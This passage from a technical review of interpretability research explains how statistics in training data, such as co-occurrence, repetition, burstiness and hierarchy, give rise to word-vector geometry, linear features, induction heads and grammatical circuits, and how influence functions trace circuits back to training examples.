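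The third row is the most relevant to whether data can supply features. Direct factorisation uses only counts and standard linear algebra, with no network or gradient descent, yet it nearly matches word2vec. Plain PMI does badly because its extreme values for rare pairs dominate the fit.

In this setting the third premise of the argument for learning from data clearly holds, because even a partly grown direction lowers the loss. But the derivation for random starting weights is not yet rigorous, though Karkada and colleagues expect that it can be made rigorous. It also covers only models in which a word has the same vector whether it is the current word or a neighbour.

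The order of learning also depends on the loss. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to a simplified model of next-token training, where concepts again emerge as the main directions of the data's statistics. The model learned these concepts one after another with ordinary squared error, but all at once with a reweighted version of it.

### Why analogies become parallel offsets

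Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point close to "queen", though word2vec's loss has no term that rewards this. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a model in which each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not. Each attribute changes how often other words appear near the word, independently of its other attributes. For example, if "throne" is six times as common near "king" as near "man", it is also six times as common near "queen" as near "woman".

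Independent effects multiply the probabilities, and a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. The table of PMI values is then a sum with one term for each attribute, and factorising it gives word vectors of the form

$$W_i = c + \sum_k \alpha_i^{(k)} u_k,$$

where $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ is +1 if word $i$ has attribute $k$ and −1 if it doesn't, $u_k$ is that attribute's direction, and $c$ is the same for every word. "King" and "man" differ only in royalty, so the difference between them is $2u_{\text{royal}}$. "Queen" and "woman" also differ only in royalty, so they have the same offset and the four words form a parallelogram.

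Taking the logarithm also helps with real text. Korchinski and colleagues built word vectors from Wikipedia's co-occurrence ratios and tested them on 19,544 analogy questions. Vectors built from the logarithm of the ratios did better than vectors built from the ratios themselves. In the theory, the unlogged table contains extra directions for combinations of attributes, which distort the parallelograms as the vectors gain dimensions.

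Korchinski and colleagues tested whether the offsets come from sentences that mention kings and queens together. They erased the association between the two words of every pair in an analogy family, and accuracy barely dropped. In a model with eight attributes, this would erase 256 of 65,536 entries. The rest of the table still records the difference between masculine and feminine words through their associations with thousands of other words. A corpus as a whole can therefore implicitly encode a difference that no individual sentence expresses.

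Real words fit the model only roughly. "Bank" has several unrelated meanings, and many attributes form hierarchies instead of varying independently. The offsets aren't exactly parallel either. Karkada and colleagues compared word pairs such as "went" and "going" and found a shared direction plus a lot of noise. As the vectors gained dimensions, they first captured more of the shared direction, then mostly noise.

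### Why the months form a circle

Some properties have more than two values. In several language models, the activations for the months of the year lie on a circle and those for historical years lie on a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives both shapes from one regularity in text. How often two months occur together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the calendar, so March and April have about the same association as August and September.

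In the part of the table that covers months, each row is then a copy of the row above, shifted by one place. The main directions of any table like this are waves. The slowest pair of waves rises and falls once a year, and it gives month $m$ the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right),$$

which are 12 evenly spaced points on a circle. Faster waves have smaller eigenvalues and add ripples. Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve. It also explains why a simple weighted sum of activations can recover a date or a latitude, because a handful of slow waves is enough to approximate a straight line.

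Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In the word vectors, "May" sits off the predicted circle of months because it is also a common verb. It doesn't in Gemma, which can use context to distinguish the two meanings. The curve for years also departs from the prediction, with kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that the word statistics for those years differ from the rest.

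When the experimenters erased every association between one month and another from the data, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "hurricane" are associated with particular seasons, and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to order the months. Number words, which have no season, could not order them. However, the theorems apply only to word-vector models, and nobody retrained Gemma on altered text. For language models, the evidence is therefore a close match in shape, which does not establish that word statistics cause the circle.

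### How often must two names appear together?

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for a link between frequency and features in full language models. They started with 25 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or the instrument a musician plays, and excluded one because most of its answers were the same. For each kind, they tested whether a single linear formula, $o \approx Ws + b$, could approximate the many layers that turn the subject's activations $s$ ("Miles Davis") into the activations $o$ that produce the answer ("trumpet"). They estimated the formula from eight examples, then used it to edit the subject's activations and change the model's answer. For example, an edit meant to change Miles Davis's instrument to the guitar succeeds if the model answers "guitar". The causality score is the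 share of edits that succeed.

They then counted how often each subject and answer appeared together in the training text. They studied the older GPT-J as well as OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, whose developers publish the training data in its original order. For the OLMo models, they searched about two trillion tokens and tested eight snapshots from each training run.

The causality score rose with the number of times the subject and answer had appeared together (correlation 0.82). It correlated less strongly with how often either appeared alone. Average scores passed 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 4,000 times for OLMo-1B, 1,000 times for OLMo-7B and 2,000 times for GPT-J. This held whether a relation reached that number early or late in training. The larger models needed fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish a rule.

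These thresholds describe when a linear feature becomes very likely, not when a model knows a fact. When given a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, even though the two names had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The causality score was just 44%, so the model must have recalled those facts in a way that a single linear formula doesn't capture. The study is also correlational, because it counted frequencies without changing them.

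Researchers can also use this link in reverse, to estimate what was in a model's training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict how often a name had appeared from how well the linear formula worked. They fitted it on OLMo, then applied it to GPT-J without using any counts from GPT-J's data. Its estimate for an answer word was within a factor of ten of the truth 65% of the time, compared with 42% when it used only GPT-J's confidence and accuracy, and 31% for always guessing the average. Estimates of how often two names had appeared together were little better than guessing the average.

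Individual estimates can be far off. The statistical model estimated that Boötes, the constellation containing the star Arcturus, appeared 974,550 times, but the true count was 2,817. For Princess Diana, whose true count was 27,094, it estimated 5,826 when it started from Prince William and 131 when it started from Prince Harry. The method gives a rough idea of which topics a secret dataset covered, but it can't identify the documents that produced a feature, which influence methods are designed to do.

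### Watching features appear during training

All these methods start from properties that a researcher has already thought of. Dictionary learning finds candidate features without a predefined list. It rebuilds a network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, with a penalty for using many at once. The method descends from Olshausen and Field's work on image patches. The directions it learns often have a recognisable meaning.

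Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a version called a crosscoder, which builds one dictionary for many snapshots of the same model. Separate dictionaries would leave researchers guessing which entry in one snapshot corresponds to which entry in the next. A crosscoder reads the activations $a^\theta(x)$ that a token $x$ produces in every snapshot $\theta$, combines them into a single list of feature strengths $f(x)$, and rebuilds each snapshot's activations from that list:

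$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W_{\text{enc}}^\theta\, a^\theta(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^\theta(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^\theta f(x) + b^\theta.$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. The list $f(x)$ is the same for all snapshots, but each snapshot has its own decoder $W_{\text{dec}}^\theta$, which holds the direction of every feature at that point in training. The penalty shrinks a feature's direction towards zero in any snapshot where the feature doesn't help rebuild the activations, so the direction's length shows how strongly the feature is present. As a check, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect features in individual snapshots, and these did better where the crosscoder's directions were longer.

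Ge and colleagues applied this to 32 snapshots of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, from before training until step 143,000. Some features existed in the random starting weights and slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, when almost all feature directions changed so sharply that they were nearly unrelated to their earlier directions. Once formed, features usually lasted. More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was modest (0.31).

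Before step 1,000 the loss was already falling fast. The models were learning how common each token is and which token tends to follow which, and by the end of this phase their loss was close to the best that such statistics allow. In word-vector theory, a model learns directions at the same time as these statistics. The crosscoder probably missed the directions at this stage because it penalises features that are often active, and a direction such as "government" in word vectors gives every word a coordinate.

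The later features include parts of computations. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and most features associated with induction appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In the smaller model, Ge and colleagues examined sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, then features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted the model's performance.

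*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found a similar development with crosscoders trained on two or three Pythia snapshots at a time. Early features detected particular tokens, and later ones responded to whole grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after accuracy on the test had stopped improving. Both studies used Pythia, and other model families may develop differently.

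### What pair counts leave out

Co-occurrence explains a good deal about which properties a network represents and how it arranges them, but much less about what the network does with them. The counts behind word vectors don't record word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" add the same word pairs to the counts, so no method that starts from those counts can recover who bit whom.

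The induction circuit is even harder to derive from word-pair statistics. Across a large collection of random token sequences, each written out twice, any two different tokens co-occur about as often as chance predicts, so their PMI is close to zero and factorising the PMI table finds no useful relation between them. Yet a network that can look back and copy can predict the second half of every sequence perfectly. The regularity is in how positions within one text relate to each other, which a table of word pairs cannot record.

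The circle of months has the same limit. To answer "what is five months after November?", a network could rotate the circle by 150 degrees and read off April. The circle makes that rotation easy, but the counts that produce the circle don't specify it. In the 2026 paper, Karkada and colleagues likewise treat how such pieces connect into working computations as a separate research problem. Text with enough date arithmetic would reward a network for learning the rotation, but the reward would come from questions followed by their answers, not from how often November appears near April.

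## Which patterns in text make a circuit form?

Word-pair counts don't capture the regularity that makes an induction circuit useful. To find out which statistics matter, researchers train the same kind of network on datasets that differ in one property and check whether the circuit appears. This shows which properties a dataset needs as a whole, but tracing a circuit to individual training examples takes other methods.

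### Bursts, rare items and changing labels

Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and nobody had explicitly trained the models to do it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked whether the training data was responsible. They trained a transformer on images of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image for the transformer to label. In the basic setup a character always had the same label, so the model could either memorise the labels in its weights or copy the label from an earlier appearance of the same character in the sequence.

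Two tests separated these strategies. The first used characters the model had never seen and assigned their labels at random for each sequence, so the model could find the right label only by looking back. In the second, the final character did not appear earlier in the sequence, so the model had to rely on memory.

Chan and colleagues called a sequence bursty if the final character had already appeared in it three times. Words in ordinary text also come in bursts. A surname, for example, may appear often in one chapter of a book and never again. As the share of bursty sequences rose, the model looked back more and memorised less. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. In-context learning also improved when each character had several possible labels but kept the same one throughout a sequence, as an ambiguous word tends to keep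 one meaning within a text.

Every model so far was good at one strategy and poor at the other. A model became good at both when some characters were much more common than others, with the $x$th most common appearing in proportion to $1/x^\alpha$ and $\alpha$ near 1, roughly the value for natural languages. It memorised the common characters and still learned new ones from context. Recurrent networks, an older design, never did better than chance on the in-context test, even with the same data and number of weights.

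Chan and colleagues measured what the models could do, but not which attention heads were responsible. Their training data, pairs of images and labels, was also very different from prose. Later experiments have looked for the induction circuit itself in models trained on text.

### Predicting when induction heads appear

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small transformers on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size $B$, which is the number of passages the model reads before each update of its weights, and the context size $C$, which is the length of each passage in tokens. Throughout training they recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head. This score stays low at first, climbs abruptly and then levels off, and they took the start of the climb as the point of formation.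 Across 35 models, the number of updates before that point roughly followed

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000.

For a batch of 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, $16^{0.37}$ is about 2.8 and $1024^{0.62}$ is about 73.5. Dividing 574,000 by their product gives roughly 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so the heads should start to form after about 46 million tokens. In three training runs with these settings, they formed after about 3,200 updates on average. The table compares the equation with the observed averages for larger batches.

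| Batch size (context 1,024) | Updates predicted | Updates observed | Tokens observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 128 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

With a larger batch, the heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. Earlier studies trained with different batch sizes, which helps explain why they disagreed about how many tokens the circuit takes to form.

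Model size made no detectable difference. When Aoyama and colleagues added the number of weights to the equation, its exponent was −0.003, with a margin of error of about ±0.13. The smallest model (50 million weights) and the largest (7 billion) could therefore still differ by up to about a factor of two.

The equation estimates when one head's attention first rises, not when the mechanism is complete. For the Pythia models that estimate is about 400 updates, whereas Ge and colleagues found that most features associated with induction in the larger Pythia model appeared after step 10,000. The equation may also fail for long passages. In some runs with larger contexts the heads seemed to form later, possibly because a head has more tokens to search through. Aoyama and colleagues also used a single learning rate (the size of each weight change) for all the models they trained themselves, so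 the equation's constants might differ at other rates.

Forming the circuit sooner didn't always produce a better model. With training fixed at a billion tokens, raising the batch size to 64 made the heads form earlier and lowered the final loss. Larger batches made them form slightly earlier still but raised the final loss, probably because training included fewer updates.

### How often pairs repeat, and how reliably

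The models that never formed induction heads had contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, and passages that short rarely contain the same pair of adjacent tokens twice. To test whether the lack of repetition was the reason, Aoyama and colleagues held the batch and context sizes fixed and changed only the share of passages with a repeated pair. When 30% of passages had one, no induction heads formed. Above 30%, more repetition gave stronger heads but did not clearly change when they appeared.

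They then split repetition into two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the passage "a b c d e f a b e f", the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second "a" is again followed by "b", and the second "e" by "f". But the second "b" is followed by "e" instead of "c", and nothing follows the second "f". Copying what came next the first time therefore predicts the next token correctly for two of the four repeats, so the reliability is 0.5.

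To control both quantities, Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text by choosing each token according to how often it follows the previous one in English. In the second half of each 64-token passage they imposed a chosen frequency and reliability. They trained 60 models on different combinations and fitted a boundary between the data that produced induction heads and the data that did not:

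$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

If one token in a hundred is a repeat, the reliability has to be about 0.89 for heads to form. If one in ten is, it has to be about 0.37, and if nine in ten are, 0.16 is enough. These thresholds lie on the curve where the predicted prefix-matching score is 0.5, but the transition is gradual. Some heads formed a little below the curve, for example at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3.

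How reliably a repeated token is followed by the same continuation matters more than how frequently tokens repeat. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 gives as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, yet only the first combination produced induction heads. This is probably because copying improves more on word-pair statistics when repetition is reliable. Suppose those statistics alone give the earlier continuation a 5% chance. If it actually recurs 90% of the time, predicting it at that rate lowers the loss by about 2.4 at each repeated token, or 0.24 averaged over all tokens when a tenth of them are repeats. If it recurs 10% of the time, the loss falls by only about 0.02 at each repeat, and the average stays at about 0.02 even when nearly every token is a repeat.

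In a final experiment, Aoyama and colleagues replaced the English word-pair statistics with nine artificial sets. When neighbouring tokens depended on each other, heads with high prefix-matching scores always formed if frequency and reliability were both 0.9. When each token was independent of the one before, no head scored high even at those values, although other measures showed some induction-like behaviour.

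Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, only one of the nine sets produced the circuits. Its tokens fell into categories, like nouns and verbs, and had the skewed frequencies of natural language. Burstiness, the pattern identified in earlier findings, raises frequency and reliability together, and Aoyama and colleagues describe their two measures as a more precise version of it. The skew appears to matter only in borderline cases, and it is unclear whether it helps or hurts, because more skew weakened in-context learning in Chan and colleagues' image task.

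### When a shortcut fits the data equally well

Repetition makes copying useful, but a network could learn to copy in the wrong way. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a special trigger token appears twice and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. In the sequence "k m p ! x r s n !", the trigger is "!" and the answer is "x".

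In the training data, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the first answer and the second trigger (three in this example). If there are $\ell$ filler tokens each time, the second trigger is at position $2\ell+3$ and the answer is at the midpoint, $\ell+2$. A model can therefore get every training example right by copying the token at the midpoint, without matching any tokens. This shortcut fails when the gaps differ. In "k ! x m p r s n !", the answer is still "x", but the token at the midpoint is "p".

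Kawata and colleagues proved that the variety of gap lengths decides which rule the model learns. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with gap $\ell$, their measure is the max-sum ratio:

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

$R$ is 1 when every gap is 3, and drops to about 0.27 when gaps from 3 to 8 are equally common. With $N$ different trigger tokens, there are two cut-offs for $R$, both proportional to $1/N$. The trained model answers correctly for every combination of gaps when $R$ is below the lower cut-off, and fails on some combinations when $R$ is above the higher one.

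The proof tracks how the first training step changes the attention weights. Each gap length strengthens its own positional link. A gap of 3 links position 9 to position 5, and a gap of 4 links position 11 to position 6. Every sequence, regardless of gap, also strengthens the link from a trigger to the token after its earlier occurrence. Varied gaps therefore spread the positional signal over many weak links, while the matching signal accumulates in one place. Longer sequences contribute less because attention starts out spread evenly over all their tokens, which is why $R$ divides by $\ell$. With this division, $R$ roughly equals the strength of the strongest positional link relative to the matching link. More triggers make the general rule harder to learn, since each trigger needs its own matching link and gets only a share of the signal.

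Adding more short gaps is an inefficient way to get the general rule. The number of different lengths needed grows exponentially with the number of triggers if the gaps start at 1, but roughly $N$ lengths are enough if they start at about $N$. Longer sequences take more compute to process, and the mixture that meets $R \le 1/N$ with the least compute uses gaps from 1 to $N$, with each gap appearing in proportion to its length.

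The setting is much simpler than real training. The transformer has one layer, its weights start at zero, and each of its two weight matrices gets a single large update. Each position's input also includes the identity of the previous token, which supplies the first half of the induction circuit, much as Olsson and colleagues' change to the keys did. The theorem therefore explains why the model learns one of two ways of attending over the other, but not how the whole circuit forms. As a check, Kawata and colleagues trained an ordinary three-layer transformer on the same task. More varied gaps again shifted it from the shortcut to the general rule, though less sharply.

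The modular-addition network needed a penalty on large weights to favour a general rule over another solution that fitted the training data equally well. The proof for the trigger task involves no such penalty, so varied data is enough to favour the general rule in that task.

### Does hierarchy explain several mechanisms at once?

Natural text is also hierarchical. A document's topic shapes its paragraphs, and each paragraph shapes its sentences. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) propose that this one property gives rise to induction heads, function vectors and the Hydra effect. A function vector is a compact internal representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. In the Hydra effect, later parts of a network compensate when an experimenter disables an earlier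 one.

Rohweder and colleagues first compared two artificial datasets. In the hierarchical dataset, each sequence had one hidden variable, similar to a topic, that influenced a second hidden variable for each segment. Both variables affected a token that followed a fixed cue near the segment's end. The flat dataset had the same segments and vocabulary but no sequence-wide variable. Identical transformers developed all three mechanisms on the hierarchical data and almost none of them on the flat data. The Hydra effect was clear when the researchers disabled single heads but much weaker when they disabled whole layers.

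They then generated two larger corpora. The first came from a grammar that expanded each document into segments, then sentences, then subjects, verbs and objects, and that changed which words were common from one document to the next. In the second, each token depended only on the few before it. The model trained on the first corpus formed induction heads abruptly at about 6,000 steps, on a trajectory similar to that of OLMo-1B, which was trained on real text. Its function vectors strengthened from about the same point. The model trained on the second corpus developed neither induction heads nor function vectors.

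Induction heads can form without hierarchy in the training text. They formed reliably on Aoyama and colleagues' artificial text, which had no topics or phrases, only word-pair statistics with some repetition imposed. Rohweder and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that hierarchy is necessary for all three mechanisms.

Repetition may also explain part of the difference between the two small datasets. In the hierarchical one, the sequence-wide variable makes the token after the cue more likely to match the token that followed it in earlier segments (higher reliability, in Aoyama and colleagues' terms). The grammar also makes words bursty by giving each document its own common words. Hierarchy could therefore be one of several ways for earlier text to carry information about later text that fixed word statistics don't capture. The case for hierarchy is stronger for function vectors,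 because they summarise something that holds across a whole sequence.

### A circuit for subject–verb agreement

Much less is known about which data produces circuits other than induction. One of the best-documented grammatical circuits handles subject–verb agreement, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (October 2026), Yao, Boguraev and colleagues followed this ability through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410M.

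Until step 512, the models favoured singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, the typical Pythia-410M model got 97% of sentence pairs right, and its accuracy changed little afterwards (92% at the end). But the circuit kept changing. At first, two attention heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B carried the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, a different head, two layers earlier, was the most important. In most runs, fewer and fewer neurons accounted for the same share of the effect.

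At the end of training, 18 neurons and one attention head explained most of the behaviour in Pythia-1B. When the researchers replaced these parts' activations with their averages, the model lost 78% of its preference for the correct verb. When they instead inserted activations from the same sentence with "keys" changed to "key", or the reverse, the model moved 83% of the way towards the other verb. The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia.

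Yao and colleagues studied finished training runs and didn't vary the data, so their results cannot show which sentences or statistics produced the circuit. They suggest that the early, diffuse version acts as a scaffold for the later one, but they don't identify what causes the change. As with the induction heads in Fittschen and colleagues' runs, the data did not determine which heads formed the circuit. The same text rewarded agreement throughout training, but the parts that implemented it changed.

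### Learning to parse sentences of varying shape

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, November 2026) varies the data for a grammatical computation. The sentences come from an artificial grammar with three levels. Each hidden symbol expands into two or three symbols on the level below, and the symbols on the lowest level are the visible tokens. The model predicts the last token of each sentence from all the tokens before it.

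In one training set, every symbol expands into three, so all sentences have the same tree shape and 27 tokens. In the other, each symbol expands into two or three with equal probability, which gives 1,872 possible shapes. Phrases begin and end at the same positions in every sentence of the first set, but a model trained on the second has to infer the boundaries, because two neighbouring tokens might form a phrase by themselves or belong to a phrase of three.

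The best possible method for such data is the inside–outside algorithm. Its inside pass works upwards from the tokens. For each stretch of the sentence, it calculates how likely each hidden symbol is to have produced it, using the results for shorter stretches. Many of these candidates are wrong, because tokens can look like a phrase by accident. The outside pass then works downwards, using the rest of the sentence to rule out candidates that don't fit, until only plausible last tokens remain.

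Parley tested both kinds of model on sentences where every symbol expands into three, a shape found in only about one in 8,000 sentences in the varied training set. The models' loss fell in steps, and the grammar's statistics predict its value at each one. The grammar has eight symbols per level and permits a quarter of the possible combinations, so the first two tokens of a triple narrow the last to about two candidates, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Early in training, a model that has seen varied shapes cannot tell whether the last token completes a pair or a triple, which adds $\tfrac34 \ln 2$ to the loss, bringing it to about 1.21. Its loss fell to 0.69 once its activations represented the hidden symbol behind the previous triple, which shows that the sentence is built from threes. The two later drops likewise came as the model represented hidden symbols from further back and higher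 up the tree.

The two training sets also led to differently organised networks. When trained on one fixed shape, a three-layer transformer handled one level of the grammar per layer. When trained on varied shapes, six- and twelve-layer transformers represented the most abstract symbol by the middle of the network and used the second half to refine the prediction, much like an inside pass followed by an outside pass. Three-layer transformers never reached the best possible loss on the varied data, even with more neurons and much longer training.

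Parley used simple classifiers to read the hidden symbols from the activations, but this does not show whether the network uses those symbols as the algorithm would. The experiments also compare only one tree shape with the full mixture, so it is still unknown how many shapes a dataset needs before a transformer organises itself this way.

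## Which training examples built a given circuit?

Experiments that vary a whole dataset show which statistics a circuit needs. Researchers can also start from a circuit in a trained model and look for the training examples that strengthened it. The most direct test would delete one example and train the model again. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes such a test for a 194-token passage, placed in one of the 256 rows of the batch at step 200 of 9,536. Each comparison needed two full training runs that were bit-for-bit identical until that step. Testing every row in a run of this length would take about 2.4 million runs, one for each row. Influence functions instead use one trained model to estimate the effect of deleting an example.

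### How an influence function works

An influence function estimates how a measured quantity would change if one training example counted for more. At the end of ideal training, the average loss is at a minimum, so its gradient is zero. Giving an example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ adds a push of $\epsilon\nabla L(z)$, and the weights $\theta$ move until the curvature of the average loss balances it:

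$$H\,\Delta\theta + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z) = 0, \qquad \Delta\theta = -\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the measured quantity $f$, and dividing by $\epsilon$, gives the influence of $z$ on $f$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,f) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ shows how the loss on the example $z$ changes with each weight, and the minus sign reverses it to point in the direction that would improve the prediction of $z$. The Hessian $H$ records how sharply the average loss curves in every direction. Its inverse shrinks the movement where it would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data and enlarges it where the loss is flat. Multiplying by $\nabla f$ converts the movement of the weights into a change in $f$. A positive result means that more of $z$ in the training data would raise $f$.

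Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, which it predicts for every input. Training on the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$ sets $\theta$ to their average, 3. The gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the curvature is 1, so if $f$ is $\theta$ itself, the influence of the 6 is 3. Duplicating that example adds 1/3 to its weight in the average loss, so the formula predicts that $\theta$ will rise by 1, to 4. The true average of 1, 2, 6 and 6 is 3.75. The formula gets the direction right but slightly overestimates the rise, because it extrapolates from the effect of a very small change in the example's weight.

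For a language model, the obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which would have almost 200 trillion entries for a model with 14 million weights. A common approximation, EK-FAC, handles each layer separately and estimates its curvature from two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs, this replaces about 268 million entries with two tables of 16,384 entries each. EK-FAC then uses the gradients of individual examples to correct the scale.

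### From a test loss to an attention head

Usually $f$ is the loss on a test example, so the scores show which training examples helped the whole model predict it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted the formula to single components:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{MDA}}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} L(z)^{\top}\, \hat H_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} f_{\text{probe}}.$$

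Here $f_{\text{probe}}$ measures how well one component performs its function, and $\theta_{\text{sub}}$ contains only that component's weights. $\hat H$ is the approximate Hessian for those weights.

For an induction head, the probe uses random token sequences that repeat. At each repeated token, it measures how much the head's output directly raises the score of the token that followed it the first time. The calculation covers all of the head's weights, including those that compute queries and keys and those that determine what information the head moves. For a previous-token head, the probe measures the head's average attention to the preceding token, and the calculation covers only the query and key weights.

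Restricting the formula to one head also leaves out indirect effects. A document that strengthens a previous-token head helps the induction head that uses that head's output, but the induction head's score doesn't include this effect.

Scoring an entire corpus would still take too much compute, so Chen and colleagues scored only the examples the model trained on while each head was forming. For the induction head they studied in Pythia-14M, these were the 1,024,000 examples from steps 1,000 to 1,999.

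### Deleting and duplicating the top examples

A high score is only a prediction, so Chen and colleagues tested it by retraining Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights. In most tests they took roughly the top tenth of the scored examples, such as 100,000 of 1,024,000 for Pythia-14M. In some runs they inserted extra copies of these examples, and in others they discarded the examples' gradients so the weights never responded to them. In control runs, they did the same to an equal number of random examples.

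Duplicating the top examples made induction heads form sooner, and deleting them delayed or weakened the heads. Deleting random examples had almost no effect. The results for previous-token heads were similar.

The top examples were full of repetition. One was an XML file of colour settings in which long blocks of characters recur almost unchanged. Others were LaTeX documents, computer code, database rows and a string that keeps repeating "Aczg". A person cleaning a dataset might well throw some of these away. Repeated pairs and triples of tokens didn't fully explain the examples' effect. Chen and colleagues built a comparison set with the same repeated pairs and triples, matched for subject area and predictability, and it helped the head less.

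Examples chosen for one induction head also scored about ten times higher for the model's other induction heads than for most of the remaining heads. Adding or deleting these examples changed the other induction heads too. The ranking therefore seems to identify data that promotes induction heads in general.

The researchers then had a language model extract about 900 patterns from the top 2,000 examples and write programs that generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised induction scores at the end of the test period by 10–16% across the four model sizes. Patterns taken from the 14-million-weight model helped the 160-million-weight model more than its own patterns did. The structure of the examples seems to matter more than their subject.

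### Why no small set of examples is responsible

The top tenth of examples carried up to half of the total positive influence and affected how quickly the head formed. Chen and colleagues describe these examples as necessary, but the model could form the head without them. The runs with deletions and the runs with duplicates eventually reached similar scores. The remaining nine tenths of the examples still carried at least half of the positive influence, which was enough to build the head more slowly.

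The induction score climbs abruptly, but influential examples were spread evenly through the period the researchers analysed. They replaced the top examples from steps 1,400–1,500 with top examples from earlier or later steps, and these worked as well. The abrupt climb therefore doesn't come from a sudden supply of special data.

In the most extreme test, they randomly discarded the gradients of 95% of the examples during part of this period, and the head still grew stronger. Each training step used 1,024 examples, so about 51 remained. A random sample of 51 still includes some repetitive text, and its average gradient points in roughly the same direction as the full batch's, with more noise. Similarly, a small random poll can estimate an election result without relying on any particular voter. The head depends on a regularity that recurs throughout the corpus, and almost any large enough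 sample contains it.

The model had already trained on full batches before the masking began, so this test doesn't show that the head could form from 5% of the corpus alone. The test also concerns a circuit that helps predict most kinds of text. A feature for one obscure person might depend on a handful of documents, and deleting those could remove it.

Individual heads were less predictable in Pythia-160M, the largest model. After an intervention, some induction heads weakened while others strengthened, possibly compensating for the loss. A ranking of training examples made for one head can therefore be more useful for predicting whether the model will learn induction than for predicting which head will perform it.

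### A stronger signature can be useless

Prefix-matching scores show that a head has the attention pattern of an induction head, but not that the model relies on it. Chen and colleagues looked for a wider effect by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the average loss over the first 50. A model that makes good use of earlier text has a much lower loss at the later position. Interventions that strengthened induction heads widened this gap, and those that weakened the heads narrowed it. Chen and colleagues present this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. But repetitive documents could also strengthen other mechanisms that use earlier text, so induction heads may not account for the whole change.

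In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested whether data designed to exercise the circuit makes a better model. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights on the Pile, a large public text collection, and inserted short copying exercises. Each exercise was 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. At first, half of the ordinary passages began with an exercise, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. Comparison models were trained on natural text alone, with the same amount of computation.

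In the two smaller model sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier. The best exercise mix also produced slightly more of them, for example five instead of three in the smallest model. At a billion weights, however, the model trained on natural text had clear induction heads earlier in the network and in more places.

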